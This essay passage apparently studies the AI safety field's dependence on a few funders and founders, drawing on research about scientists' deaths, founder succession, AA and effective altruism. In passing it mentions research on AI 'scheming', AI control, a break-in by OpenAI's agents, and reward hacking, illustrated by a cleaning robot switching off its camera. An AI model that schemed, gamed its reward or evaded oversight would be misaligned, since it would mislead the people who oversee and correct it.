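| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
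| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Eight others | About $62 million | About $238 million | Various |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and would supply about 54% in 2026. These shares are approximate because some of the $1 billion will go to catastrophic risks other than AI, and because the table counts grants twice if they pass through two funders. The table also leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

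Moskovitz's influence goes beyond Coefficient. He provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and helped pay for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grant scheme that Habryka announced in July. Yudkowsky and Soares are two of the 15 part-time evaluators who advise the scheme's donors on how to distribute about $45 million. Yudkowsky therefore has a small formal role in funding the field, which someone else could take over.

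Donations from employees of AI companies may soon reduce the field's reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, but that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the companies, if funded by these donations, could depend on their share prices. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

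In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen, the founder of Manifund, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. One respondent quoted Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another comment was that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI stalled.

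Some funders have tried to protect their independence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient invests in an AI company, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. These rules deal with conflicts of interest but would not replace money lost in a crash.

### Leaders nobody chose

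In 2026 a member of the community argued that AI safety still had leadership but no longer had recognized leaders. People had once looked to Yudkowsky's or Karnofsky's essays for direction, but now they looked to Coefficient because it had the money and to Anthropic because its research and forecasts set trends. They also looked to the people around Constellation, a research centre where staff from Redwood, Anthropic, Coefficient and the evaluator METR mix. Lunch conversations there could give people information and influence that outsiders lacked.

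The writer thought that many of these people had earned their influence, and did not accuse them of conspiring. The objection, borrowed from Jo Freeman, was that a community cannot take back power it never formally gave. Journalists also choose people to speak for the community, and those people may resent the role as much as the community does. The writer proposed a formal leadership as the remedy.

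A sceptical reader replied that the disagreements are too sharp. People who want to ban advanced AI and people who want to build it safely may not belong to one movement. Another cited the biblical warning to the Israelites about what a king would take from them. A more hopeful reader suggested grouping members by their views and giving each group seats in a kind of parliament. But an election needs a list of voters, and AI safety, unlike the Sierra Club, does not have one.

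A parliament of researchers could not make Moskovitz fund its decisions, so the remedy is weaker than the diagnosis. A more practical protection is to have several funders with different tastes and to publish the reasons for large grants.

Organizations that answer to members, and whose leaders don't need Constellation's approval, have also entered the argument. Unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did religious groups and safety organizations such as Pause AI.

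### A field that reviewed its own work

Critics also say that the founders' habits have persisted in the field after the founders lost control of it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field's culture to transhumanism, the rationalists and effective altruism, and note that only a minority of the people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a background in technical AI research. They connect the rationalists' influence with other scholars' complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

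Transformer reports that researchers often publish on LessWrong or as preprints, where their friends are the most likely readers. It also reports complaints from academics in language processing that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Researchers who avoid academic venues told Krueger that they already work with everyone they want to reach, don't know how to write academic papers, or are too busy.

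The most specific warning concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. A group of researchers compared this work with the ape-language research of half a century ago, when scientists were too ready to see what they hoped for. The group observed that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The group wanted more rigorous work because it took the danger seriously.

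Some insiders agree. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (EuanMcLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who named insularity, too much abstract argument and closeness to the leading AI companies among the movement's errors. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, but the interviewees had little reason to attack their own field. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

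The main reply is that academic review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Review in computer science has also deteriorated, as overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to review papers. Researchers throughout machine learning now post their work before review, so AI safety is less unusual in this respect than it looks.

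The conference figures suggest that the criticism is partly out of date. Reviewers accepted hundreds of interpretability papers, most of them by people with no detectable tie to the older safety organizations. But in eight years the three conferences accepted only 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control (keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to misbehave). Some of this work appears at workshops, which the count excludes. Still, outside reviewers have given the least scrutiny to some of the claims that most distinguish AI safety from ordinary engineering.

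### The loss of one person

Moskovitz could do the field the most damage by deciding to stop funding it. He and Tuna pay for roughly half of it, and no other donor could quickly replace them. His death might matter less than his withdrawal, provided Tuna kept giving and they had already set aside enough of their fortune for grants. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, would be easier to replace, because the foundation has 217 staff who know its grantees. If Tallinn left, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round would lose more than half its money.

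If Anthropic lost Dario Amodei or OpenAI lost Sam Altman, the company would still have its models, computers and researchers. Outside researchers would be hurt more if a company restricted access to its models, which any chief executive could do. The field's social ties would also survive a founder's departure, because they connect hundreds of friends, couples and former colleagues. A scandal would threaten those ties more. After Bankman-Fried's fall, people who had never worked for him came under suspicion, and a scandal at Anthropic could have the same effect.

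Books and essays depend least on their authors. *Superintelligence* stayed in circulation after Bostrom lost his institute. Campos and Schiff find that researchers still use words the founders' circles popularized, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (how readily an AI system lets people correct it). If an author were disgraced, their work might disappear from reading lists while the vocabulary remained in use.

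If Yudkowsky left, MIRI would lose the co-author of its bestseller and its best-known advocate of a worldwide halt. Sanders and Casar could still pursue their bill, and researchers at hundreds of laboratories could continue work that he never directed.

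## What statistical and organizational studies show about losing a leader

Some researchers have compared many fields or organizations that lost a leader with similar ones that did not, because a single history cannot show what would have happened if the founder had stayed. Deaths allow the most reliable comparison, since boards and investors usually dismiss a leader for a reason, such as falling income, that would have changed the organization anyway.

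### When an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this idea on American life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They selected 12,935 star scientists, about 5% of the profession, based on grants, citations, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

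To define a dead star's subfields, the study took each paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, a position that usually belongs to the head of the laboratory. It then used PubMed, a database of medical research, to find the papers most similar to it in title, abstract and subject keywords. The method ignored who had worked with whom, so it did not favour the star's collaborators. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 of these last-author papers. For one of them, on how yeast forms spores, PubMed found 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in all, most of them very narrow.

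To find comparisons for each subfield, the researchers looked in the same journal and year for papers that had similar numbers of authors and citations and were written by living stars of similar age. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C. The matched papers gave them 31,142 control subfields, which had followed much the same path as the dead stars' subfields until the deaths. Any later difference was probably due to the loss of the star and not to the normal rise and decline of a research topic.

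Compared with the controls, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Suppose a subfield would have produced 100 papers if the star had lived. Former co-authors typically wrote about 11% of the papers, so they would have written about 11 and other people about 89.

| Who wrote the papers | If the star had lived | After the star's death |
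|---|---|---|
| Former co-authors | 11 | 8.7 |
| Everyone else | 89 | 96.7 |
| Total | 100 | 105.4 |

The insiders lose more than two papers, but the subfield gains about five. In the actual data, the total rose by 5.2%, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The change in who wrote the papers is much better established, and it grew over the following years. The increase was largest among highly cited work. Outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1% of medical research rose by about 38%, while their least-cited papers did not increase.

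Most of the additional authors came from other subfields and had published little or nothing in this one, so they were not the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions, used newer ideas and cited the star less, but they seldom overturned the star's findings. Their total output did not rise, because they were writing these papers instead of papers on other subjects. The subfield gained, but there is no sign that biology as a whole produced more.

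An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), followed the collaborators themselves, using 112 stars who died suddenly and 5,267 pairings of a star with a collaborator. After the death, a collaborator's quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The loss was greater for collaborators who worked on topics closely related to the star's, which suggests that they had relied on the star's ideas. It was not greatest for collaborators of the stars with the most influence over government grants, as would be expected if stars had mainly been useful for their connections.

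One study found a fall of 20.7% and the other only 5–8%, perhaps because they measured different things. The larger figure covers only papers in the dead star scientist's subfields, while the smaller one covers everything a collaborator wrote. The difference may mean that many collaborators moved to other subjects.

### What keeps outsiders away

Few of the 452 stars had the kind of power that Karl Pearson had through *Biometrika*. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that assess grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on the scientist's own subject. After the more highly cited half of the stars died, the number of outsiders' papers rose by about 13%, compared with 4% for the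 other half. John McCarthy's avoidance of Norbert Wiener is an example of such reluctance.

A star scientist's friends may also keep outsiders out of a subfield after the star dies. After the deaths of the most cited stars, outsiders' papers increased by about 22% in subfields whose papers were only loosely related, but by 7% in subfields whose papers were closely related. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the star's former co-authors often wrote papers together or sat on NIH panels. Many of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers present them as correlations.

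The 2015 working-paper version of "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" concluded that star scientists tend to keep their dominant positions "a bit too long". The published article was more cautious, noting that gatekeeping might help a new field because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's work. AI safety was a new field for most of its history.

The conference papers show that outsiders have entered AI safety without a founder dying first. Yudkowsky's departure could still affect agent foundations, MIRI's old specialty, where his former colleagues might lose a source of ideas and few outsiders might take their place.

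Funding also differs. After a star died, the number of NIH grants supporting former co-authors' papers fell by about 23%, and the number supporting outsiders' papers rose by about 12%. The NIH could fund the outsiders because its budget did not depend on the star, whereas AI safety's private donors may stop giving when a founder they trusted leaves.

### Founders of magazines and start-ups

Research on organizations has produced less consistent results. Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, found earlier studies in which a change of leader helped, harmed, or had no effect on the organization. In the 1960s, Oscar Grusky linked changes of manager in baseball teams to worse results, but Gamson and Scotch reanalysed his data and found no visible effect. Poor results can also cause a change of leader, which makes it hard to tell what the change itself did.

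Haveman and Khaire suspected that the effect of losing a founder depended on how strongly the founder believed in a cause. They expected a zealous founder to be harder to replace than one who mainly wanted to make money, because a successor with the same commitment is hard to find. They tested this on 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, many of which promoted a religion or a social reform. They judged how ideological each magazine was from its prospectus, in which the founder set out its aims. By 1860, 2,040 of the magazines had closed. Founding editors had left in 256 cases and founding publishers in 241, so most magazines never lost their founders.

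Haveman and Khaire found that ideology strongly influenced how a founder's departure affected a magazine's chance of failing. It also influenced how much the founder's job, as editor or publisher, mattered. They had expected losing an editor, who chose the articles and set the tone, to do more harm than losing a publisher, who handled money and printing. They had also expected a church or college behind the magazine to help by finding a like-minded successor. Their records cover only about 40% of the magazines published in the period, and short-lived ones are the most likely to be missing.

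The distinction between editor and publisher is useful for understanding AI risk organizations. MIRI has changed its chief executive, the equivalent of a publisher, several times, while Yudkowsky has remained the equivalent of its editor. Those changes went smoothly, but they are weak evidence about how MIRI would manage without him.

Company founders can lose their jobs because they have succeeded. Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* studied 202 internet start-ups and found that founders became more likely to be replaced as chief executive after finishing a product or raising money from outside investors. A growing company needs different skills, and the new investors have the power to replace a founder who lacks them. A simple comparison of start-ups with and without their founders would therefore confuse the effects of succession with those of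 earlier success.

Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim studied whether start-ups could still change direction after a founder left. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* reports that start-ups that had lost a founder were much less likely to move to a new industry or a new place, and that the risk of stagnation almost doubled in an economic downturn. Investors often dismiss a founder because they want a change of direction, but J. Daniel Kim argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* that they may be removing the person with the most authority to make it. However, a founder with long experience in the original industry may resist change.

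This looks like the opposite of what happened in the life sciences, where subfields took up new ideas after a star died. The difference is probably because anyone can start publishing in a subfield, but redirecting a company requires its owners' consent. If the same is true of AI risk, losing a founder could make an institute more rigid and the wider field more open. MIRI's turn from research to policy fits the prediction about institutes, since it happened while the founder was there and had his support.

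### Disgrace spreads further than grief

Stars who die usually leave their reputations intact, so these studies cannot show what a scandal does. Research on scientific misconduct is more relevant. In 2017 Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger reported that when a journal retracted one of a scientist's papers, other researchers cited that scientist's earlier, unretracted work about 10% less. Citations fell more for eminent scientists than for others, but only when the retraction was for misconduct rather than an honest mistake.

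Hussinger and Pellens found in 2019 that people who had once worked with a scientist guilty of misconduct, but had no part in it, received 8–9% fewer citations afterwards than a control group. They attributed this to stigma by association, and pointed out that the stigma gives colleagues a reason to keep quiet about misconduct, because exposing it could damage their own careers.

A death leaves collaborators with fewer ideas, while a scandal makes other people doubt the work those collaborators have already done. Effective altruists faced similar doubts after FTX collapsed. The damage could be greater in AI risk than in science. Citing a paper is free, and a reader can check its methods, but a donor or politician who cannot judge an argument about AI has to rely more on the reputation of the person making it.

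### Alcoholics Anonymous and the National Council on Alcoholism

Statistics can show that some organizations survive the loss of a founder better than others, but not what their members did differently. Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer's 1986 comparison of two non-profits is the best-known evidence on that question. Conger (1999), in *Charismatic and Transformational Leadership*, calls it the only major study of how charisma is routinized.

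Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) began in 1935, when Bill Wilson and another drinker found that they could help each other stay sober. The National Council on Alcoholism, a body for public education, began in 1944 under Marty Mann, who had herself recovered through AA. Trice and Beyer regarded both Wilson and Mann as charismatic. They concluded that Wilson's charisma had passed into his organization and that Mann's had not, and they gave five main reasons for AA's success:

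1. It developed an administration that could carry out the mission without the founder.
2. Rites and ceremonies passed some of the founder's charisma on to ordinary members.
3. Written and spoken traditions preserved the message, above all *Twelve Steps and Twelve Traditions*, which turned Wilson's own recovery into a method.
4. Members continued to identify with the original mission.
5. The successor resembled the founder and was committed to the same mission.

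The council mostly lacked these things. Mann's philosophy never became a standard text, and by the time of the study people there rarely mentioned her or her ideas. Yet the council survived, so an organization can outlast its founder without keeping much of the founder's authority.

Two cases cannot show which of the five reasons mattered. *How is charisma routinized?* describes a later attempt to separate them by computer simulation, using a case study of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers. A simulation can test whether the theory is consistent, but evidence from more organizations is needed to show that it is right.

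The fifth reason is particularly doubtful as general advice. Conger notes that companies rarely find a second charismatic leader and usually appoint a manager, as Apple did after Steve Jobs. When he went back to the charismatic business leaders he had studied in the 1980s, all of them had left their organizations and little of their influence remained. Founders' habits that do survive may stop being useful. Thomas Watson of IBM wanted his salesmen to wear dark suits so that they would feel like executives, but decades later the dress code had become a symbol of conformity.

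Some political movements outlive their founders without becoming thoroughly institutionalized. Andrews-Lee studied two of them in *Charisma lives on*: those founded by Juan Perón in Argentina and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. She looks for an explanation in citizens' deep emotional attachment to the movements.

AA may also have become bureaucratic, although its literature denies that its leaders have any authority and many researchers have treated it as an organization that avoided bureaucracy. Awbrey (2008), in *Becoming Bureaucratic*, divides its history into a charismatic period up to 1949, a patriarchal one in which Wilson acted as a father figure, and a bureaucratic one from 1972, the year after Wilson died. Narcotics Anonymous, which borrowed AA's steps and traditions, also became bureaucratic. A written tradition can therefore preserve a founder's message without preserving the kind of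 organization the founder wanted.

AA has clearly survived, with nearly two million members and more than 106,000 local groups according to *Twelve Defining Moments in AA History* (2008). But Tournier (1979), in *Alcoholics Anonymous as Treatment and as Ideology*, argued that its dominance had held back new treatments and discouraged doctors from helping problem drinkers early. If he was right, AA's success in preserving its founder's ideas made it harder for others to try better ones, much as a living star scientist can discourage outsiders from entering a subfield.

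The same could happen in AI safety if its institutions preserved their founders' assumptions about which dangers matter. The mistake would also be harder to detect. AA can count how many people stop drinking, but years without an AI catastrophe might mean that the safety work succeeded, that the danger was smaller than the founders believed, or that the catastrophe has not happened yet.

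## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers can compare thousands of subfields or magazines, but only a few movements resemble those around Galton, Wiener or Yudkowsky. The table compares ten cases on the five questions posed at the start. It leaves out the Resilience Alliance, because there is little evidence of what changed after Holling died, and Anthropic, because its seven controlling founders are all still there.

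| Case | How the founder's role ended | Who held the money | What people could teach | Rival centres | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British eugenics | Galton died, and Pearson later retired | The university, under Galton's bequest | Correlation and the analysis of variation | Fisher's and Egon Pearson's departments | Statistics and human genetics |
| Eugenics Record Office | Davenport retired | Carnegie | Little that geneticists accepted | University laboratories | Sterilization laws |
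| Cybernetics | Wiener broke with his colleagues, then died | Mainly the armed forces and foundations | Feedback and model neurons | AI laboratories | Ideas in other fields, and a small society |
| Campaign against DDT | Carson died | Several separate groups | How to test eggshells and bring lawsuits | Many | The campaign, which won |
| Sierra Club | Members voted against Brower, who resigned | Dues-paying members | Lobbying and publicity | Friends of the Earth | The club and the wider movement |
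| MIRI | Yudkowsky stayed, but others manage it | Its board, which relies on gifts | Probability and decision theory | AI companies and newer institutes | The institute |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford closed it under Bostrom | Oxford | Ways of reasoning about risk | The Centre for the Governance of AI, among others | People and ideas |
| Effective altruism | Its best-known donor went to prison, and MacAskill lost standing | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | How to compare causes | Dozens of charities | The movement and most of its organizations |
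| OpenAI | The board dismissed Altman for five days | Investors, above all Microsoft | How to build AI models | Microsoft | The company, with Altman in charge |
| AI safety as a field | Its early leaders lost their central place | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Techniques for testing and studying models | Hundreds of laboratories | A larger field |

Something survived in all ten cases. That is less encouraging than it looks, because a movement that vanishes completely seldom gets a historian.

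### Does scandal destroy movements?

None of the ten cases is a clear example. Bankman-Fried's fraud ended the Future Fund, but effective altruism recovered much of its strength. UCL took Galton's and Pearson's names off its buildings but kept their statistical methods. Bostrom's institute comes closest, but Oxford had restricted the institute's hiring more than two years before his old email became public.

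The best support for the claim comes from a comparison that an effective altruist made. EA Forum's *Movement collapse*, an index of writing on how the movement could fail, lists the study under May 2025. Its author looked for movements that met four conditions:

1. They began and grew among an academic or intellectual elite.
2. They gained influence by persuasion and did not seek power directly.
3. They suffered a damaging crisis that was at least partly their own fault.
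4. They then went into decline.

The five cases include New Atheism, a campaign against religion led by four bestselling writers, which split in 2011 in a quarrel over sexual harassment. The Saint-Simonians followed a French utopian socialist who died in 1825. His two main disciples fell out, and a French court convicted one of them of offending public morality. The Technocracy movement wanted engineers to run North America's economy and replace prices with energy certificates. Its leader, Howard Scott, embarrassed his supporters with a confused speech in January 1933. Frank Buchman, who founded Moral Re-Armament, a religious movement for personal reform, thanked heaven in 1936 for Hitler's stand against communism.

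The fifth movement was early Quakerism. In 1656 James Nayler, a prominent preacher, rode into Bristol in imitation of Christ's entry into Jerusalem, and Parliament punished him savagely for blasphemy. George Fox, the Quakers' founder, responded by organizing the movement more tightly and sharing control of it. While he was in prison in 1666, other leaders wrote a common set of disciplinary rules. The Quakers later flourished in the American colonies.

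Only the Quakers recovered. The author concluded that effective altruism probably would not regain its earlier influence, and expected its organizations to last for some time while people gradually stopped using the name.

The author acknowledged that they were not a historian, had set themselves a deadline, and had worked from memory, the internet and a language model's suggestions, which they checked by searching. They also acknowledged that they had assumed effective altruism was in decline without trying to prove it, and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism criticized this in the comments. They called the Quakers, the study's one success, the weakest match for its rules, because Quakerism spread among ordinary people and the state caused part of its troubles by persecuting it.

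The fourth rule is a more serious problem because it admits only movements that declined. In an invented example, 100 movements suffer a scandal. Sixty recover within a year and 40 decline, of which 8 later recover. The overall recovery rate is 68%, but a researcher who looks only at the 40 would find a rate of 20%, the same as in the forum study. The sample of five cases is also so small that, even if it were random, one recovery would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

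It is also hard to say which movements failed, because a movement can lose its name and its leader's reputation and still have a thriving successor. Former Saint-Simonians helped to finance French railways, and one of them, Michel Chevalier, negotiated the 1860 free-trade treaty with Britain, although the movement has been described as leaving little behind. Moral Re-Armament and Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) both grew out of Buchman's Oxford Group, though Moral Re-Armament counts as a failure. According to *Alcoholics Anonymous* (2003), Bill Wilson had joined the Oxford Group before another member introduced him to Bob Smith, with whom he started AA.

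The forum author suggested that movements fade when they no longer explain what people think is wrong with the world. This seems to me at least as good an explanation for the failures as scandal. New Atheism lost much of its purpose when the religious right became less central to American politics, and Roosevelt's New Deal made the Technocrats' predictions of economic collapse look mistaken. On this view, a scandal does the most harm when people have stopped caring about the problem the movement addresses. By 2026 the public had become more alarmed about AI, so AI safety was not in that position.

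### Does dispersed leadership protect them?

Effective altruism after FTX fits this claim well, and so does the campaign against DDT, which several groups could carry on without Carson. The forum author agreed, and judged that three of the five movements each had a single leader who had discredited everyone involved and would not give up control.

Dispersed authority limits the damage one person can do, but it does not always hold a movement together. Nobody could speak for the whole of cybernetics, and it dissolved. New Atheism had four public faces and still broke apart. Repair may need somebody with the standing to set rules. The Sierra Club survived Brower's defeat because it had a central board that everyone recognized, and the Quakers recovered partly because their leaders could tell local groups how to behave.

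A simpler explanation for effective altruism's survival is that its largest donors' money was safe. If Moskovitz had been the fraudster, dozens of independent boards could not have paid their staff. The forum author also saw this danger and thought dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna became riskier in a movement without other strong centres.

Members tend to describe the looseness as a matter of principle. Shanil Wijesinghe, a member, told AFP (in a report carried by eNCA) at a conference in October 2026 that effective altruism was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". This looseness makes it easier to leave, and also easier to stay after a scandal, because members do not have to defend anyone.

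### Money and rules, or a chosen heir?

Chosen heirs have a poor record. Galton chose Pearson, who did build a department, but General Semantics shows that an heir may resolve few of a movement's problems. Alfred Korzybski founded it in the 1930s to train people to think more clearly, and Sempere (2019), in *Why do social movements fail*, calls it "the previous rationality movement". After Korzybski died, its institute and its magazine competed for the same funds. The most prominent remaining figure, S. I. Hayakawa, ran for president of the society behind the magazine, promising that it was "built on the subject and not the man". He won, then left to run a university. By 2003 the institute was considering a merger with a different university to survive.

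Unlike General Semantics, the Sierra Club had members' dues and an election whose result both sides accepted. In the economic study of law, too, institutions took the place of a successor. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a review he wrote for Open Philanthropy after leaving MIRI, Muehlhauser (2017) describes how the organizer Henry Manne trained law professors and judges in economics. By 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended his seminars. In the 1980s the Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at elite law schools, and other schools followed so as not to fall behind. After that the subject had professors and students in many places and did not need another organizer like Manne.

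Four cases count against the claim. The Eugenics Record Office had an endowment, Bostrom's institute had millions of pounds unspent, and OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman. The Global Priorities Institute closed despite an orderly succession. In the first two cases, a parent body controlled the money and could shut the organization down, so money protects an organization only if no one else can withhold it. At OpenAI, the staff would not accept the board's use of its legal right, so a formal rule gives little protection if people can defeat it by leaving.

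Peronism also fits the claim poorly, but for a different reason. Its policies are vague and its party organization is weak, yet politicians won power long after Juan Perón's death by presenting themselves as his heirs. An heir nobody appointed can evidently revive a movement with few effective rules. This may work less well in research than in politics, because a newcomer to research needs correct ideas as well as support.

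The rival explanation is that success produces both money and good rules. The Sierra Club was growing quickly in 1969, and growth makes it much easier to survive a bad quarrel. I still put more weight on control of the money than on the choice of a successor, but I can't separate the effect of that control from the effect of growth in these cases.

### Do teachable methods outlast founders and organizations?

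This claim has the strongest support of the four. Correlation outlasted Pearson's laboratory, as feedback did the Macy meetings and the Twelve Steps did AA's Bill Wilson. Muehlhauser gives figures for bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Doctors had neglected the subject, so teachers used the available textbook, written by two bioethicists, and generations of students learned its four principles.

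AI safety had a similar moment in 2016. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's earlier arguments were about machines that did not yet exist. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei co-wrote, with turning such worries into a technical agenda. *Concrete Problems* described five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. A student can build a small example of this and try to fix it without holding any opinion about human extinction.

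General Semantics is the clearest case in which being teachable was not enough. It had a textbook, an institute and courses, but the courses shrank over the years from about three weeks to a weekend. Sempere's "nagging doubt" is that they did not work. He adds that other schools of thought, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, kept rediscovering the main insights of General Semantics, so people did not need Korzybski to learn them. The Eugenics Record Office also taught summer courses, but the methods it taught were bad.

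This suggests another explanation, that methods last because they are useful or true, and teaching only spreads them. The evidence is also biased, because people have forgotten most of the methods that students learned and dropped.

A method, or even a name, may also outlast the founder's purpose. Penrose used Fisher's statistics against eugenics. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s as the building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, but when the American government backed a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it largely left him out and paid for more feasible work in chemistry and materials. Muehlhauser thinks that Drexler's supporters may have hurt themselves by courting the public before they had done much technical work and by disparaging chemists, though he is very unsure how much difference this made.

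Something like this could happen to AI safety, because its techniques also help make chatbots more reliable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would have researchers publish their materials and disclose how they tested a system for bad behaviour. Outsiders could then check claims that the community now accepts partly on reputation. These rules would help good methods last, but they would not make the people using them worry about superintelligence.

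### The collapses that effective altruists imagined in 2019

In August 2019 another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum described four ways the movement could disappear or stop doing useful work by 2024.

| Scenario | What would go wrong | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequestration | Leaders attend only to prominent members, and the rest leave | Senior figures met by invitation and many members saw a lack of leadership, but participation was growing again |
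| Attrition | Members drift away faster than newcomers arrive | Participation fell in 2023 and 2024, then recovered |
| Dilution | Newcomers misuse the ideas until the name means little | Opponents did more than newcomers to change what the name suggested |
| Distraction | Members mistake the life of the community for doing good | Jacobin made this charge about the movement's grants, while Robinson said global health still received more money than AI |

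Each scenario has recognizable elements, but none came true. All four unfold gradually, while the real crisis took about nine days. A reader asked at the time what would happen after a fraud at one or more of the leading organizations. The essay's author replied that they had considered sudden shocks, including a scandal, but left them out. They believed the movement had enough separate centres to survive a scandal at one organization, but that a scandal involving several would be much more dangerous.

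That exchange was a better forecast than the essay. FTX had funded many organizations, so its collapse hurt them at the same time, though the movement survived. The author had also been "horrified" at the thought that admitting to being an effective altruist might one day harm a career. By early 2024, nearly a third of the members surveyed had stopped using the name. The author also noted that a shrunken movement could continue some of its work if it kept "a billionaire or two", and the movement did keep them.

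### Movements that left no record

All these comparisons draw on movements that someone has written about. Muehlhauser says he chose his cases partly for their likeness to AI risk in 2016 and partly because good sources were available. A circle of 40 people who gave up a year after their founder died would have left him no sources. The missing cases are probably mostly failures, which would make movements look hardier than they are. The forum study's fourth rule makes them look more fragile, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

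The AI cases also overlap. MIRI, Bostrom's institute, effective altruism and Anthropic have shared donors, staff and readers, so four similar outcomes would not be four separate pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, because when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in 1888, Galton asked how many of the societies had copied one another.

A better study would list movements before looking at how they ended, and record each one's money, rules and leaders year by year. A study on the Effective Altruism Forum tried something close to this with new research fields. It counted the helpful conditions each field had in a given year, such as funders willing to take risks, early prototypes and networks of researchers. Fields with more of these conditions were more likely to become self-sustaining soon afterwards. Nobody seems to have done a similar study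 of movements that lost a founder.

### Where AI risk is different

AI systems change so much within a year or two that a safety technique, or a founder's expertise, can go out of date, whereas DDT was the same chemical in 1972 as when Carson wrote about it. This makes it harder for a movement to settle into a routine. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society quotes the observation that "perpetual environmental change and the shifting of goals" can hold back routinization, and adds that some leaders deliberately stir up crises to remain indispensable. People who warn about AI do not have to invent the changes, but the effect on their institutions may be similar. MIRI has moved from building AI to studying it and then to campaigning against it, and after each change the staff had to rely again on their leaders' judgement about what to do next.

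The fortunes involved are also much larger. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million was enough to help remake medical ethics in the late 1960s and 1970s, while Anthropic's founders alone have pledged more than $100 billion. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That figure covers all causes, but it is about 65 times what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. The opinions of a few people about which work matters could therefore reshape the field faster than any founder's essays did.

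There is no good historical parallel for a movement whose members work in large numbers for the companies they fear. Carson did not draw a salary from a pesticide manufacturer, and Wiener refused military money. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, repeats a former Anthropic employee's recollection that an interviewer asked whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job depended on his answer. Such hires bring concern for safety into a company and may be able to influence it from inside. But their donations then depend on the company's share price, and Stock argues that utilitarians find it easy to persuade themselves that what benefits them also benefits the world.

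The closest warning comes from American conservative lawyers, who set up law firms in the 1970s to oppose government intervention. Local businessmen supported the firms but dropped their principles whenever intervention helped their own companies. A 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation recommended that conservative donors depend less on business, and many of them changed what they funded. The conservatives had other money to turn to, but AI safety has less of it because even donors outside the AI companies may hold much of their wealth in AI.

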